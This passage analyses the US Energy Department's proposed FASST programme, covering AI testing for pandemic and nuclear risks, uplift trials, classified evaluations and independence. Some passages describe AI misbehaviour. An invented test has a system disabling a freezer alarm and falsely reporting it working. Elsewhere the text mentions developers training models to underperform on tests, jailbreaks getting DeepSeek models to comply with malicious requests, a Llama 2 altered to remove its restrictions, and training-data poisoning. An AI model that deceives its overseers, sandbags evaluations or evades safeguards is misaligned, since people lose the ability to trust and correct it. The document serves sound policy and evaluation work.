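Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024), in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI*, gave the fullest answer on behalf of the Johns Hopkins centre. They wanted the government to give priority to AI that could help cause a pandemic, whether by making it much easier to bring back a dangerous virus or by helping someone create a new one. They started with the outcome to prevent, then worked back to the abilities that would make it possible and the data that would give a model those abilities. They recommended four steps:

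1. **Define the hazardous abilities.** The department would choose abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, and work with scientists and policy experts to watch for new ones. It could borrow from the White House's 2024 policy on risky biological research.
2. **Set thresholds before testing.** Each threshold would be a measurable result with a planned response if a model crosses it. Their example was the AI company Anthropic, which ties sets of safeguards to levels of ability.
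3. **Evaluate the model before release.** The tests should be repeatable and give results in numbers. They could include red-teaming, automated benchmarks, controlled trials with human participants, and checks for abilities that are completely new.
4. **Apply safeguards in tiers.** The further a model goes past a threshold, the stronger the response. The options run from checking who the users are to stopping development altogether.

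The order of the steps matters because a laboratory that sees its results first may be tempted to choose a threshold its model already passes, especially if it has spent a lot of money on the model. Medical researchers register their main measure of success before a trial for much the same reason.

Hanke and colleagues thought the approach would also work for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. They did not propose any thresholds, which are the hardest part to set. A benchmark score is easy to measure, but it is hard to judge how much a model with a given score raises the chance of a pandemic. Hanke and colleagues acknowledged that few people are qualified to make that judgement.

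They also distinguished chatbots from specialised biological models. The main concern with a chatbot is that it will give non-experts knowledge that experts already have. A biological model, which might learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, could give experts knowledge that nobody had before. Testers can compare a chatbot's answers with existing knowledge, but they may have nothing to check a new biological design against.

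Making the design in a laboratory to see whether it works could create the danger the testers are trying to prevent. Hanke and colleagues therefore opposed laboratory tests of pandemic-level abilities. They recommended "safe proxy" tests, in which researchers check a similar ability using a harmless microbe. These tests are much safer but less conclusive, because a model that does well with a harmless microbe may do worse, or better, with a dangerous one.

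Hanke and colleagues added that testers should examine models in combination with other tools. One model's output might become dangerous when a second model refines it or an automated laboratory carries it out. Testing combinations is much harder, because their number grows quickly and new tools appear after the test is over.

The four steps do not include checking that the safeguards work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended such checks a month later, in advice to AISI on chemical and biological models. It also recommended tools to detect highly sensitive biological data in training datasets, which would let staff find the data before anyone trains a model on it.

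### An invented uplift trial

"Uplift" is how much more people can do with an AI model than without it. Hanke and colleagues suggested measuring it in controlled trials. The following trial is invented, and its task is harmless.

A laboratory has built a chatbot and wants to know whether it would help non-specialists plan difficult laboratory work. Testers choose a harmless procedure that specialists consider about as hard as the work they are worried about. They recruit 200 science graduates and randomly split them into two groups of 100. Everyone has two days and an internet connection to write a plan, but only one group can use the chatbot. Specialists then pass or fail each plan without knowing which group it came from.

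The testers write down their rule before they start. If the chatbot raises the pass rate by at least 10 percentage points, the laboratory will let only approved people use it. If it raises the rate by at least 30 points, the laboratory will not release it.

In the group without the chatbot, 20 of the 100 plans pass. In the group with it, 34 pass. The estimated uplift is 34 − 20 = 14 percentage points, and its standard error is

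√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 100) = 0.062, or 6.2 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of roughly 2 to 26 points. The whole interval is above zero, so the chatbot probably helped, but the true uplift could be above or below the 10-point threshold.

Under the testers' rule, the estimate of 14 points triggers the restriction on users. The laboratory could have released the chatbot freely if the testers had imposed restrictions only when the whole interval was above 10 points, but not if they had allowed free release only when the whole interval was below 10 points. A threshold is incomplete without a rule for handling uncertain estimates, and the choice of rule depends on whether the testers should have to prove that a model is dangerous or the developer should have to prove that it is safe.

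#### What the testers can conclude

The testers randomly assigned people to groups, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain a gap this large. This is good evidence that this version of the chatbot helped people like these with this task when they had two days to do it.

They should be more careful with a reassuring result. If 20 plans had passed in each group, the estimated uplift would be zero, but the interval would run from about −11 to +11 points. A trial of this size could find no difference without ruling out an uplift of 10 points.

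A larger trial would give a more precise answer. To tell a true uplift of 14 points from one of 10, the testers would need to cut the margin of error from about 12 points to 4, which would take more than 900 people in each group. The specialists would then have to mark more than 1,800 plans, and Hanke and colleagues had warned that such specialists are scarce.

Whether a chatbot exceeds the threshold also depends on how uplift is measured. If a chatbot raised the pass rate from 1% to 3%, the increase would be only 2 percentage points, far below the threshold, but three times as many people would have succeeded. For a rare and catastrophic harm, the threefold increase may be more important.

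More participants would not fix the trial's other limits. A good plan does not prove that someone could carry it out. The volunteers may have been less determined than a real attacker, who could spend months on the task and get help from others. The trial also included no experts, who might gain less from a chatbot or might use it to do something new.

The result also depends on the chatbot's safeguards. If the chatbot refused many requests, the testers measured the combined effect of the model and its refusals. That is the right measure for a chatbot that stays on the laboratory's own computers. If the laboratory plans to let people download the model, the testers should repeat the trial without the safeguards, since users could remove them.

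### Failures without a malicious user

An uplift trial cannot detect a system that causes harm that nobody intends. In its *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024), the Center for AI Policy asked the department to test for "technical risks, which occur without malicious actors" as well as for misuse. This request was closer to the senators' concerns about deception and autonomous action than anything in question 3(c).

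Such a test needs a different design. In an invented example, testers might ask an AI system to cut the electricity bill of a simulated laboratory. The system could save power by switching off the alarm on a freezer full of samples, which no sensible manager would want. The testers record everything the system does and compare it with the system's report. If the system switches off the alarm, it has acted against human intentions without any malicious instruction. If it also reports that every alarm is working, the testers may have evidence of deception, though they would still have to rule out a mistake.

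Testers would count how often the system fails across many different tasks. These tests have no natural comparison group because they don't measure how much the system helps someone. Testers would also need to consider whether the system behaves better in a simulation than it would in a real laboratory.

The Center for AI Policy wanted the department to work with AISI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to adapt safety tests to the department's circumstances. The two organisations would have brought experience with general-purpose models, but the laboratories' own specialists would have been more useful for judging answers about nuclear weapons.

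### What to publish

Hanke and colleagues wanted the department to keep much of the testing secret. A detailed account of what a biological model can do, and how testers got it to do so, could guide an attacker. Even a brief public statement that a model gives useful information about biological weapons might draw attackers to it. Secrecy also protects the test, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to answer them badly and so seem less dangerous than it was.

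The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the department's work. Hanke and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, a government forum where company staff with security clearances could discuss risks and red-teaming results with officials. The forum would have kept developers informed, but the public would still have had to trust the participants.

They were also cautious about releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters). Anyone with the weights can run the model privately and modify it. Hanke and colleagues cited a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that someone had altered to remove its restrictions. The altered version was significantly more likely than the original to give information about biological weapons.

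They recommended that the department not fund models likely to create pandemic-level risks unless a formal review found that the benefits outweighed the dangers. Staff would keep any such model private and protect it against hackers and insiders, and would also withhold the weights of a safer model if someone could make it dangerous by modifying it. This advice applied to FASST's planned biology models.

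Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, took nearly the opposite view. It wanted the department to make its work public by default and to involve the open-source community in red-teaming. It rejected "security through obscurity" and argued that problems are found faster when many people can examine a system. But it acknowledged that the rapid spread of open technology is a "double edged sword".

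Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy, also favoured open weights in its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024), because independent researchers could then inspect the models. It accepted that some uses of AI call for limits on access. It suggested red-teaming, rigorous safety tests and phased release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before releasing it more widely.

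The two sides were partly concerned with different problems. Mozilla's examples were discriminatory answers and software vulnerabilities, which developers can usually correct once someone reports them. The Johns Hopkins centre was worried about knowledge that could help start a pandemic, which nobody can take back once it spreads. Developers also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Mozilla's argument is persuasive for a model of battery materials, but much less so for one that designs viruses.

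Phased release helps only while the developer controls access, so the tests have to come before the weights are public. The Center for AI Policy proposed using test results to decide which parts of a model the department releases and how strictly it checks users' identities. The department could then have published most scientific models and withheld the few dangerous ones, if its tests could tell them apart.

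## What secure facilities would the work have used?

FASST's AI work would have taken place at the national laboratories' existing sites, with new computers and test equipment added. Neither the department's published descriptions of FASST nor either version of the Senate bill proposed a new secure building for AI testing.

At a hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 12 September 2024, Manchin called it common sense to use facilities "that we have already built and maintain" (*The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025). In a request for information that day, the Department of Energy asked how it could use its "existing assets", which it said included facilities run by the NNSA.

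The closest thing to an order to build facilities came from outside FASST. In October 2024 Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He told the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to build, "where appropriate", computing facilities that could use frontier AI for scientific research and intelligence analysis. For nuclear safety tests he asked only for "infrastructure", which staff could provide by setting up a secure system in a room they already had. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) lists these duties and then describes FASST, so a reader could easily mistake the facilities for part of the proposal.

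### Computers, data platforms and testbeds

The computing component of the U.S. Senate bill would have required the Secretary to support both classified and unclassified supercomputers in department-owned facilities. A classified computer sits on a network cut off from the public internet, and only people with security clearances can use it.

The laboratories already had powerful computers. In *Testimony of Dr. Shaun Gleason*, Gleason (2024) listed three exascale machines, at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore, that could train and test the largest foundation models, though Livermore's was not due until later that year. Gleason, who connects open science with national security work at Oak Ridge, also said his laboratory had worked with Microsoft and the chip-maker AMD on software to train a trillion-parameter model on Frontier. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training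 one, so a shortage of computing power was unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing.

The senators wanted classified and unclassified data platforms for research on AI risk but did not describe them. Such a platform might hold test questions, model answers and scores so that several laboratories could compare results, with anything secret kept on a classified platform.

In July the senators asked for "early-stage" testbeds, and in November the committee added "application-stage" ones without defining either. Presumably researchers would have tried out a new chip or algorithm on the first kind, and used the second to test a nearly finished system in realistic conditions. Oak Ridge already had something like the second kind in its Cyber Operations Research Range, which, according to Gleason, helps the US Navy test commercial AI defences against hacking before buying them. Fu's office was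 also responsible for testbeds before FASST. *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), a set of Department of Energy slides, lists "making testbeds available" among the office's duties under the 2023 executive order.

The Secretary would also have had to use the department's supplier screening tools to make sure computing equipment came from trusted suppliers. A tampered chip could leak secrets or change a test result. The rule would have applied only to what the department bought, so it would have given testers no assurance about a model lent by a company.

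### The proposed AI centres

Laboratories would have competed to host the bill's eight or more AI research centres. Each centre would have brought together laboratory, university and company staff under a director employed by the host laboratory. It would have had up to seven years to reach its own research goal. The July text also guaranteed every centre a minimum yearly budget.

One purpose of the centres was to speed up the "safe and trustworthy deployment" of AI. But no centre had to test models for dangerous abilities or do classified work. In November the committee told the Secretary to make sure, as far as practicable, that at least one centre focused on applied energy, but it made no similar provision for safety.

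The AI risk programme had no assigned site either. That could have been an advantage, because tests of AI for nuclear risks are easiest to run where the weapons specialists already work, chiefly at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. A competition open to all 17 laboratories might have placed the centres elsewhere. However, a programme without its own site or director is easier to neglect.

### Why nuclear tests need secrecy

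Only a tester who already knows a nuclear secret can recognise it in a chatbot's answer, and marking that answer "correct" would confirm the secret to anyone who saw the mark. The questions can be sensitive too, because a list of the problems weapon designers find hardest would show a beginner where to concentrate.

The law is another reason. Most government secrets become classified when an official decides they should be. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "restricted data", which lawyers often call "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it.

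Under a broad reading of the Act, information can be restricted data no matter who produced it, so a chatbot's correct answer could qualify as soon as it appeared on a screen. A tester using an ordinary laptop would then have restricted data on an unprotected machine. It is unclear how far the rule applies to text from a private company's model, but Biden told the department to advise him each year whether its test findings called for action to prevent the disclosure of restricted data.

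#### How a test score can reveal an answer

Even a total score can reveal something about the correct answers. In an invented example, testers put ten yes-or-no questions to a public chatbot and keep the answer key secret. An outsider gets the questions and asks the same chatbot, so he has its ten answers but doesn't know which are right. To him, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answer keys are equally likely.

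The testers then announce that the chatbot got seven right, so the outsider knows that exactly three answers are wrong. There are 10! / (3! × 7!) = 120 ways to choose three from ten, which means the published score has ruled out 88% of the possible keys. A score of ten would have given him every secret, and so would a score of zero, because he could reverse each answer.

The outsider can do this only because he has the questions, so keeping them secret is the main protection. Testers who want to reuse the questions on the next model have another reason to keep them secret.

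### A classified evaluation, step by step

Biden's memorandum outlines how the NNSA should test models for nuclear and radiological risks. It was separate from FASST, but the Senate's AI risk programme would have needed much the same procedure.

Testing was voluntary, so the developer first had to agree to it. Lawyers for the developer and the government then had to settle who could use the model and what would happen to the copy afterwards. Biden asked for "technical and legal tooling" to make transfers quick and secure, whether the model was government-owned, company-owned or free to download.

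The testers next need access to the model. They can connect to it on the company's servers, but over an ordinary connection they can ask only unclassified questions, because whatever they type leaves the secure network. To ask classified questions, they usually need the model's weights on a classified computer. Staff can download the weights of an open model and carry them in. For a private model, the company has to hand over the weights, which are its most valuable property.

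Los Alamos has shown that a company's AI model can run on a classified system, though it did so for research and not for a safety test. In 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and a model's weights in locked metal briefcases, according to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. By August the laboratory was running OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers from several NNSA laboratories share (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the chatbot had access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data.

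Once the model is installed, people with clearances run the tests. Fu told the Senate hearing that the NNSA paired data scientists with nuclear and radiological specialists. Under Biden's outline, the testers would use automated question sets, which staff would update regularly, and an interface for red-teaming by hand. They would test the model as it arrived and, where appropriate, again after fine-tuning (a short period of extra training) or other changes that might make it more capable, since an attacker with the weights could make the same changes.

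A model on a classified network can't search the web or use other online tools, so testers must supply substitutes or accept that they are testing a weaker system than the public uses. If they fine-tune the model on restricted data, the new version may itself be classified.

The questions, answers, marks and modified copies then stay on the secure system. Laboratories don't normally return a disk that has been in a classified machine, so the developer should expect the laboratory to keep or destroy its copy.

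Biden gave the NNSA 30 days to finish its initial evaluation of a model. The department had another 30 days to share the results with AISI, as far as secrecy rules allowed. AISI was the main channel for warning a developer that its model could seriously harm public safety. Employees with clearances might see the details, while others might learn only that the model needed stronger safeguards on some broad topic. The President would get a yearly report, but the department had no duty to publish anything.

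Plans for classified chemical and biological tests were less advanced. Biden asked for a roadmap within 210 days and, within 270 days, an Energy Department pilot project to provide specialists and facilities. The roadmap had to include safeguards to keep others from mistaking the tests for an attempt to develop weapons.

### What secrecy costs

Qualified testers are scarce because they must understand AI or weapons, preferably both, and hold a clearance. A clearance normally requires US citizenship. Fu said at the hearing that companies pay considerably more than the laboratories, and Gleason said he had lost staff to industry. Another witness, Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures, said that 59% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States but only about 20% of those earned their first degree there. Some of the rest have since become citizens, but the clearance rules probably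 still exclude many of the country's best AI researchers.

The work is also slow. The NNSA's 30 days began only when it received the model "at an appropriate classification level", so they did not include negotiation or transport. A company could release its model before the tests finished.

The department runs the tests and also has a large say in what is secret, which makes its work even harder for outsiders to check. Senator John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, complained at the hearing about a study of counterintelligence at the laboratories. He said that MITRE, a government contractor, had produced an unclassified report in April 2023 and that the Secretary of Energy had then classified it, perhaps to hide the department's failures. The Secretary may have had good reasons, but the public cannot tell without seeing the report. It would be equally unable to judge a disputed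 AI evaluation that the department had classified.

Companies also have reasons to hesitate before placing their model weights at a laboratory. RAND, a research organisation, describes weights as encoding a model's core capabilities, and argues that protecting them will take heavy investment in security. Anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. A copy at a laboratory is one more to guard, and Barrasso described the laboratories as under constant surveillance by Chinese intelligence. A classified network may well be safer than a company's own servers, but the company has to rely on the government's assurance that it is.

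### Proxy tests and summary findings

Doing less of the work in secret can reduce these costs. Biden put AISI in charge of unclassified AI testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and reserved classified tests for questions that needed them. He gave all testing for nuclear risks to the Energy Department.

Proxy tests take this further. Hanke and colleagues had recommended harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology, and Los Alamos National Laboratory planned such an evaluation with OpenAI, in which experts would use ChatGPT while carrying out a safe laboratory procedure. A nuclear version might use hard questions about published reactor physics. People without clearances could write the questions and grade the answers, and outsiders could repeat the test. But testers would have to give several models both the proxy and the classified test to find out how well proxy scores predicted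 skill at weapons design, so proxies can reduce the secret work but not replace it.

Under the other proposal, the department would use its yearly report to the President to briefly summarize each evaluation, list any recommended action and state whether the evaluation's methods were adequate. Officials could release a similar summary to the public, with the details removed.

A summary protects some results better than others. In the ten-question example, announcing that the chatbot got fewer than nine right leaves 1,013 of the 1,024 possible answer keys, while announcing that it got nine or more leaves only 11. The department could therefore publish good news safely but would have to be much more careful with bad news. If it published only good news, people would soon take its silence to mean bad news.

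### Screening foreign visitors

In November 2024, the Senate committee amended the bill to add a section on foreign visitors that applied to all research at the laboratories, including AI. According to the section's findings, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in the 2023 budget year, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia.

The department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence would have written a policy for assessing the risk posed by visitors and longer-term guests from countries that US intelligence agencies had described in 2024 as "engaging in competitive behavior that directly threatens U.S. national security". If the office's director had reason to suspect someone, he or she would have had to describe the risk to the laboratory and, where appropriate, recommend ways to reduce it.

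The laboratory could still have let the visitor in. But every three months the Secretary would have had to tell Congress how many such people had access, how often the director had given advice and how often a laboratory had gone against it. Laboratory managers would have known that Congress would see these figures, which might have influenced them almost as much as a veto.

The department already screened foreign visitors and, in Fu's words, placed "extreme restrictions" on classified work, so the new section would have mattered most for unclassified research, including the open models, data and testbeds that FASST's university partners would have shared. The section would not have covered employees of the department or of the contractors that run the laboratories. Barrasso's main example at the hearing was a private company's report that China had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals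 working at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021, but any of them employed by the laboratory would have been exempt.

Kaushik, who also wanted tighter security, suggested separating open and secret work more clearly. He pointed to an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, where staff meet university researchers in a building outside the gate and do secure research inside. He said many of the Energy Department's laboratories did something similar and that this should be the norm.

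The committee's addition suggests that its members worried at least as much about losing American technology as about what AI might do. They required the counterintelligence office to write a policy and gave it conditions for acting and a reporting schedule that would have started within 90 days, but they set no deadline for the AI risk programme's tests.

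## Why should the Energy Department do this work?

Officials and laboratory scientists made four arguments for FASST's safety work, piecemeal and usually as part of a larger request. First, government cannot govern AI without understanding it, and it has to build large models to understand them. Second, only the Energy Department knows enough about nuclear weapons to judge whether a model could help someone make one. Third, an official tester must be independent of the companies whose models it tests. Fourth, other countries are investing heavily, so waiting is dangerous.

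These claims do not all support the same policy. Someone could want the department's weapons specialists to test chatbots and still think it should leave building large models to companies. Much of the disagreement about FASST is over whether the department needs to build large models itself in order to test them.

### Understanding AI by building it

In written testimony for the Senate hearing of 12 September 2024, Fu said that the government needs technical capabilities of its own to "understand, accelerate, and govern" new technology. She wrote that the department could not rely on outsiders for the country's energy resilience, scientific leadership and nuclear deterrent. She described FASST's frontier-scale systems as one such capability and as critical to developing "effective AI governance and safety measures". A year earlier, Turk had told the same committee that new abilities often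 emerge in a model after a company has released it to the public.

Few people would dispute that officials should understand the AI they govern. It is harder to justify having the government build it, but there is a reasonable case for doing so. A team that trains a model knows what data went in, can inspect half-trained versions, and can train again with one thing changed. Testers who receive a finished model can find out what it does, but often not why. For example, to learn whether leaving virology papers out of the training data removes a dangerous ability, researchers have to train the model with and without those papers and compare the results.

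This argument supports training some models, but many such experiments work on small ones. It also does not show that testers need a frontier model of their own before they can do useful work, and Fu herself gave a counterexample. According to the transcript from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, she said that the NNSA had been evaluating open and proprietary models "for some time now", and that its interest predated Biden's October 2023 executive order. The department had no frontier model of its own then.

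Later evidence supports the same conclusion. AISI's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does not train frontier models. In September 2025 it published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI's testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of systems the agent could access. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

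Those testers needed skill and access to the models, but they did not have to build rival models. A supporter of FASST could reply that both results concern models that already existed. The department had promised to "predict and manage" the behaviour of large models. Prediction may well require training a series of them, and CAISI's results do not show whether it does.

The Federation of American Scientists suggested that the department use its own models to test other people's (Kaushik, 2023, *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy’s Role*), which was another reason to build them. A laboratory might, for instance, have its own model write thousands of test questions and mark the answers. On a classified network, it would want a model that it fully controlled. But it could also download an open model and run it on its own machines to do the same job.

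Kaushik supported FASST but warned that a frontier model trained on classified data could give adversaries "a single point of attack". The department would therefore have to protect the model as carefully as the data.

#### Does size matter?

The argument for building is strongest if dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models. At the hearing, Senator John Hoeven asked how to measure progress in AI, and Fu mentioned the threshold in Biden's order, 10²⁶ calculations used in training. "It's just an input," Hoeven said. Fu agreed that it was an imperfect measure of what a model can do and added that size is not always what counts.

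Stevens had put the same threshold on a slide in May 2024, with a note on what it would take to reach it: a machine running at 10 exaflops for 100 days. An exaflop is a billion billion (10¹⁸) calculations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

10 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.64 × 10²⁵,

or slightly under 10²⁶. A government programme could plausibly build a machine like that. Whether the experience would help with safety is less clear, because Stevens also warned in his backup slides that the risks could change quickly. He counted more than 600,000 language models in circulation, only a handful of them big, and noted that better data was giving smaller models the same capability. If dangerous abilities spread to small models, a laboratory that has spent its effort on one enormous model may be studying the wrong thing.

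### Computing power and staff

Lockwood, the former laboratory employee, doubted that the department could keep up with the AI industry even if it tried. He calculated that Meta had trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 54 days on a roughly exascale machine. Training it on Frontier would take at least three to six months, with nothing else running on the computer. A trillion-parameter model would take at least twice as long, between six months and a year. Either run would displace all the science that Frontier would otherwise have done in that time.

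He also thought the department was too slow. Oak Ridge took four years to move from a machine of hundreds of petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) to an exascale one, while Microsoft did so in less than two. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had disclosed that four customers accounted for almost half of its revenue in one quarter. Each bought more than the department's programmes could afford, so the department could no longer expect to shape the market.

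Stevens had a partial answer. He wanted about ten times the department's exascale AI capacity within a few years, partly so that training FASST's models would not take over the computers that other scientists used. But Kaushik told the September hearing that the computation going into AI models was doubling every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months (3.3 doublings), so a tenfold expansion that took a few years would have left the department further behind companies than when it started.

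Manchin replied that the department should not be competing with companies. He named nuclear security, genomics and advanced manufacturing as areas without an established commercial market, where private progress "does not replace the need for government research and development". Senator Angus King read out a poem ChatGPT had written about the committee, which included a senator from Texas although the committee had none. Fu then said that commercial models learn from text people have put on the internet, while FASST's would learn from scientific data whose origin the department could check. She wanted complete trust in the data for a system that helps run the power grid.

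Both replies are good reasons to build specialised scientific models, but weaker reasons to build a very large general one. They have little to do with testing commercial chatbots, which is meant to examine the product the public uses. Lockwood himself favoured small scientific models. He suggested that the department use a company's frontier model to generate high-quality training data for them, and then train them on its own computers.

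The shortage of staff affects building AI models and testing them differently. Stevens's slides listed 327 people on the team that developed Llama 3. A team that tests a model for nuclear risks can be far smaller, though its members are harder to find. Kaushik compared a laboratory with good computers and too few experts to a restaurant with fancy knives but no great chefs. If the department could hire only a limited number of AI specialists, each one it assigned to training a model would be unavailable for testing.

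Lockwood had a professional interest in the matter. He worked on AI infrastructure at Microsoft, which sells computing services, and much of his advice was that the department should work more like the industry and rely on it more, though he stressed that the views were his own. His broader judgement that the department should adopt "the AI way" deserves more caution than his estimates of training time, which are easy to check.

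### Who can judge a nuclear answer?

The department's claim to special nuclear knowledge is much harder to dispute. Turk argued that industry alone cannot fully know the relevant threats, because the intelligence and national security agencies hold much of the information. He said that the department was already using its "authoritative knowledge of nuclear weapons" to study how AI could help a country develop such weapons faster. A company that hires good physicists cannot itself authorize them to see secret weapons data.

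Fu called the NNSA "uniquely positioned" to find and reduce AI risks to its work against the spread of nuclear weapons and against nuclear terrorism. "Uniquely" is fair for that narrow task, but laboratory scientists sometimes stretched the claim further. An October 2023 presentation by Stevens and colleagues listed ten risks of AI. Five were risks to society (disinformation, surveillance, manipulation of people's behaviour, discrimination and market manipulation) and five were risks to global security (autonomous weapons, new biological agents, nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and faster cyberwarfare). Of the ten, only nuclear proliferation clearly depends on knowledge that the department controls.

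The same presentation claims that "only DOE/NNSA" could advance responsible AI research with a strong focus on science, energy and national security by tying it to the department's mission. This is close to true by definition, since no other department has that mission. Stevens and colleagues then went further, writing that the country needs the capability "for broader reasons". Here the department claims to be well qualified, but other bodies can claim the same. For example, universities and health agencies know a great deal about dangerous microbes, and testers don't need nuclear secrets to find out whether a model deceives its users.

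The laboratories had expertise beyond nuclear physics. Gleason told the hearing that Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Pacific Northwest and Livermore had each set up a group to defend AI systems against cyberattack. As an example of an attack, he described an adversary filling public websites with disinformation, knowing that developers will collect it automatically and train their models on it. These groups make the department a plausible tester of several kinds of risk. They also existed before Congress had voted on FASST, which weakens the argument that the work needed a new programme.

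The department's nuclear expertise is a reason for it to examine AI models, whoever builds them. Its weapons specialists can assess a commercial chatbot's answers just as well as they can assess those of a national laboratory's own model.

### An independent tester

In her most specific promise about safety, Fu wrote that FASST would support AISI's work with computing and other AI resources from the national laboratories and "an independent ability to detect inflection points in model capabilities". She did not define an inflection point, but presumably she meant a moment when models suddenly become much more capable. If three successive models solve 10%, 12% and 14% of a set of hard problems, and the next solves 45%, the testers have probably found one.

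Independence matters because companies choose what to tell the government about their models and have commercial reasons not to disclose worrying results. Stevens argued that anyone who regulates AI will need expertise that is "independent from the industry to be regulated", and that the department could provide it as a "trusted neutral party". Turk said that the market and customers drive companies' investments, while government can help to limit harm to everyone else. Gleason said his long-serving colleagues want to explore science objectively and without a profit motive.

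Having its own model would not necessarily have given the department the ability that Fu described. A sudden jump is likely to appear first in the most capable model, which would usually have belonged to a company. To notice the jump early, testers need early access to companies' newest models, and neither FASST nor the Senate bill would have guaranteed that access. The department's own models would have helped more with prediction, because laboratory scientists could have experimented on smaller models and published a warning if the results pointed to a coming jump. Companies can run the same experiments but have no duty to share the results.

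#### The builder as judge

The design of FASST is also open to the objection that the same organisation would have promoted the technology and looked for its faults. People who build a model have reasons to judge it favourably, because a bad safety result could delay the model, embarrass the laboratory and weaken its next request for money. Fu presented the dual role as a strength, saying that the NNSA was in a position to "both advance AI applications and identify and mitigate AI risks".

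AuroraGPT, an early effort by the laboratories to build a scientific language model, was tested by people within the project. Stevens listed eight working groups, including one that trained the model, one that tested its skills, trustworthiness and safety, and others that fine-tuned and distributed it. Internal testing is normal in software development and useful for finding faults early, but an outsider would want an independent evaluation before relying on the result.

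The department's own history can support arguments for or against giving it this work. Turk praised the Atomic Energy Commission for its "dual mission" of securing American superiority in nuclear science and learning to control the risks. Turk did not mention that the commission also both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, or that Congress abolished it in 1974 after critics came to think it could not do both properly. Congress gave its regulatory work to a separate body, which became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

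FASST's supporters could answer that the department was not asking to regulate anyone, so the comparison with the old commission is inexact. The bias would mostly have affected judgements about the department's own models. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear warheads, have long reviewed each other's technical judgements about the weapons. The department could have countered the bias in the same way, by having one laboratory test another's AI models, but Manchin and Murkowski did not require this in the AI risk programme.

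The department would not have been fully independent of companies either. In its response to the department's request for information, SIIA (2024) said that FASST would need "close collaboration between DOE and industry" to succeed, and Fu called partnerships with companies foundational. The department buys its supercomputers from technology companies and would have depended on AI developers for access to their private models. A tester that relies on companies in these ways may hesitate to publish harsh results about them.

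#### Public trust

Lockwood viewed the department's public standing more favorably, arguing that it had kept public trust in nuclear fission, a technology with civilian and military uses, through several decades and administrations. He saw partnership on safe and trustworthy AI as a "key area of promise".

Senator Josh Hawley gave a less flattering history at the September hearing. He thanked the people of Oak Ridge for their part in the Manhattan Project, then said that nuclear waste there and in St. Louis had not been disposed of properly, with severe effects on the Oak Ridge community. He wanted the government to compensate people who had been exposed to radiation. These failures suggest that some of the laboratories' neighbours would not accept "trusted neutral party" as a description of the department. Hawley was not talking about AI, though, and old failures with waste are weak evidence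 of how carefully today's scientists would test a chatbot.

### Would it have duplicated AISI?

Senators raised duplication several times, mostly out of concern that other agencies would repeat the department's work. In 2023 Manchin wanted the country to build on the department's existing work "rather than creating duplicate new programs at other agencies", as AIP reported. A year later he asked the witnesses whether Congress had paid the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to recreate what the laboratories already did. Fu did not agree, and said that the foundation trains people and gives grants, while the department handles problems that need large teams and large machines. King also asked about overlap, but only in quantum and advanced computing.

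The more obvious overlap was with AISI. Senator John Hickenlooper, who thought the country was getting "the cart before the horse" on AI safety, asked Fu how the department worked with the institute's parent agency, NIST. She replied that the department and NIST were preparing an agreement and that the NNSA hoped to share what it had learned from its tests. Hickenlooper did not accuse the department of duplication, but he suggested that the White House science office should coordinate the various efforts.

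The department has a clear reason to test AI models for nuclear risks, because AISI could not do so alone. But the Senate's list of risks also included malware, deception and AI systems that act against human intentions, all of which AISI could have tested for without the department. If both agencies had done this testing, they might have asked a company for the same model, used different methods and given the company conflicting advice. They would also have competed for the few qualified testers.

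Some overlap in testing is worth paying for because a result is more believable when two teams reach it separately. If their results differ, at least one team can learn from the difference. This works only if the teams share their methods and agree in advance who will deal with the company that developed the model. The Senate bill's sponsors provided for consultation with the Commerce Department but did not say which department should lead on which risk.

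### Is delay dangerous?

Turk told the committee in 2023 that governments around the world were investing in AI as a national asset and that the United States must "move faster or risk falling behind". He expected China's investments to reach nearly $27 billion by 2026. He warned that if the government and industry did not act, they could face "technological surprise" from countries that did not share American values.

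Manchin made the same case in September 2024 with a chart that put China's share of high-quality AI research papers at 37% and the United States' at 13%. To him, it showed "how far we are behind". He used papers because the US government did not trust China's spending reports, which is also a reason to be careful with Turk's figure.

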